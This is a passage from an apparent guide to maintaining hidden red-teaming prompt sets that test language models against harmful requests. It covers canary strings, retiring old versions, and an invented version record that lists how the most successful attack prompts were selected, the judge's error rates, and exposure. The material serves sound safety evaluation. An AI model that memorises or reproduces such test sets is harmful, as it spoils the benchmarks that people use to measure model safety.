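| The product has new features, such as tool use | Update the coverage table | Build a new version |

(Searching online for the canary is safer than searching for the prompts, because a search reveals them to the search company.)

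A developer can keep running a retired set on each new version of a model to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, since a harmful response to an old prompt is still a fault. But the builder should stop using the set to rank models or to support claims that a model is safe. Ghosh and colleagues set a similar rule for AILuminate. Anyone who publishes results from a superseded version must label them "obsolete", and new results from it may appear only in scientific papers that also report the latest version.

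### A record for each version

A short public record lets readers judge a set even when most of its prompts are hidden. This one is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, replaces 1.3; 50 hidden anchor prompts in common |
| Sources | 160 seed requests from two public benchmarks and 90 new ones |
| Selection rule | Most successful prompt for each seed request, then the most successful of the rest; at least 30 prompts per harm |
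| Development models | Five open-weight models, one with hardened defences; exact versions listed |
| Judge | Catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, based on 600 human-labelled responses to this set |
| Coverage | 500 English single-turn prompts; 11 harms and 9 of 17 attack mechanisms; no tool use or images |
| Exposure | 250 prompts public; hidden prompts sent to three companies' servers; 14 test runs so far |

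Most of these entries are fixed at release, but the builder has to update the exposure entry after every test.
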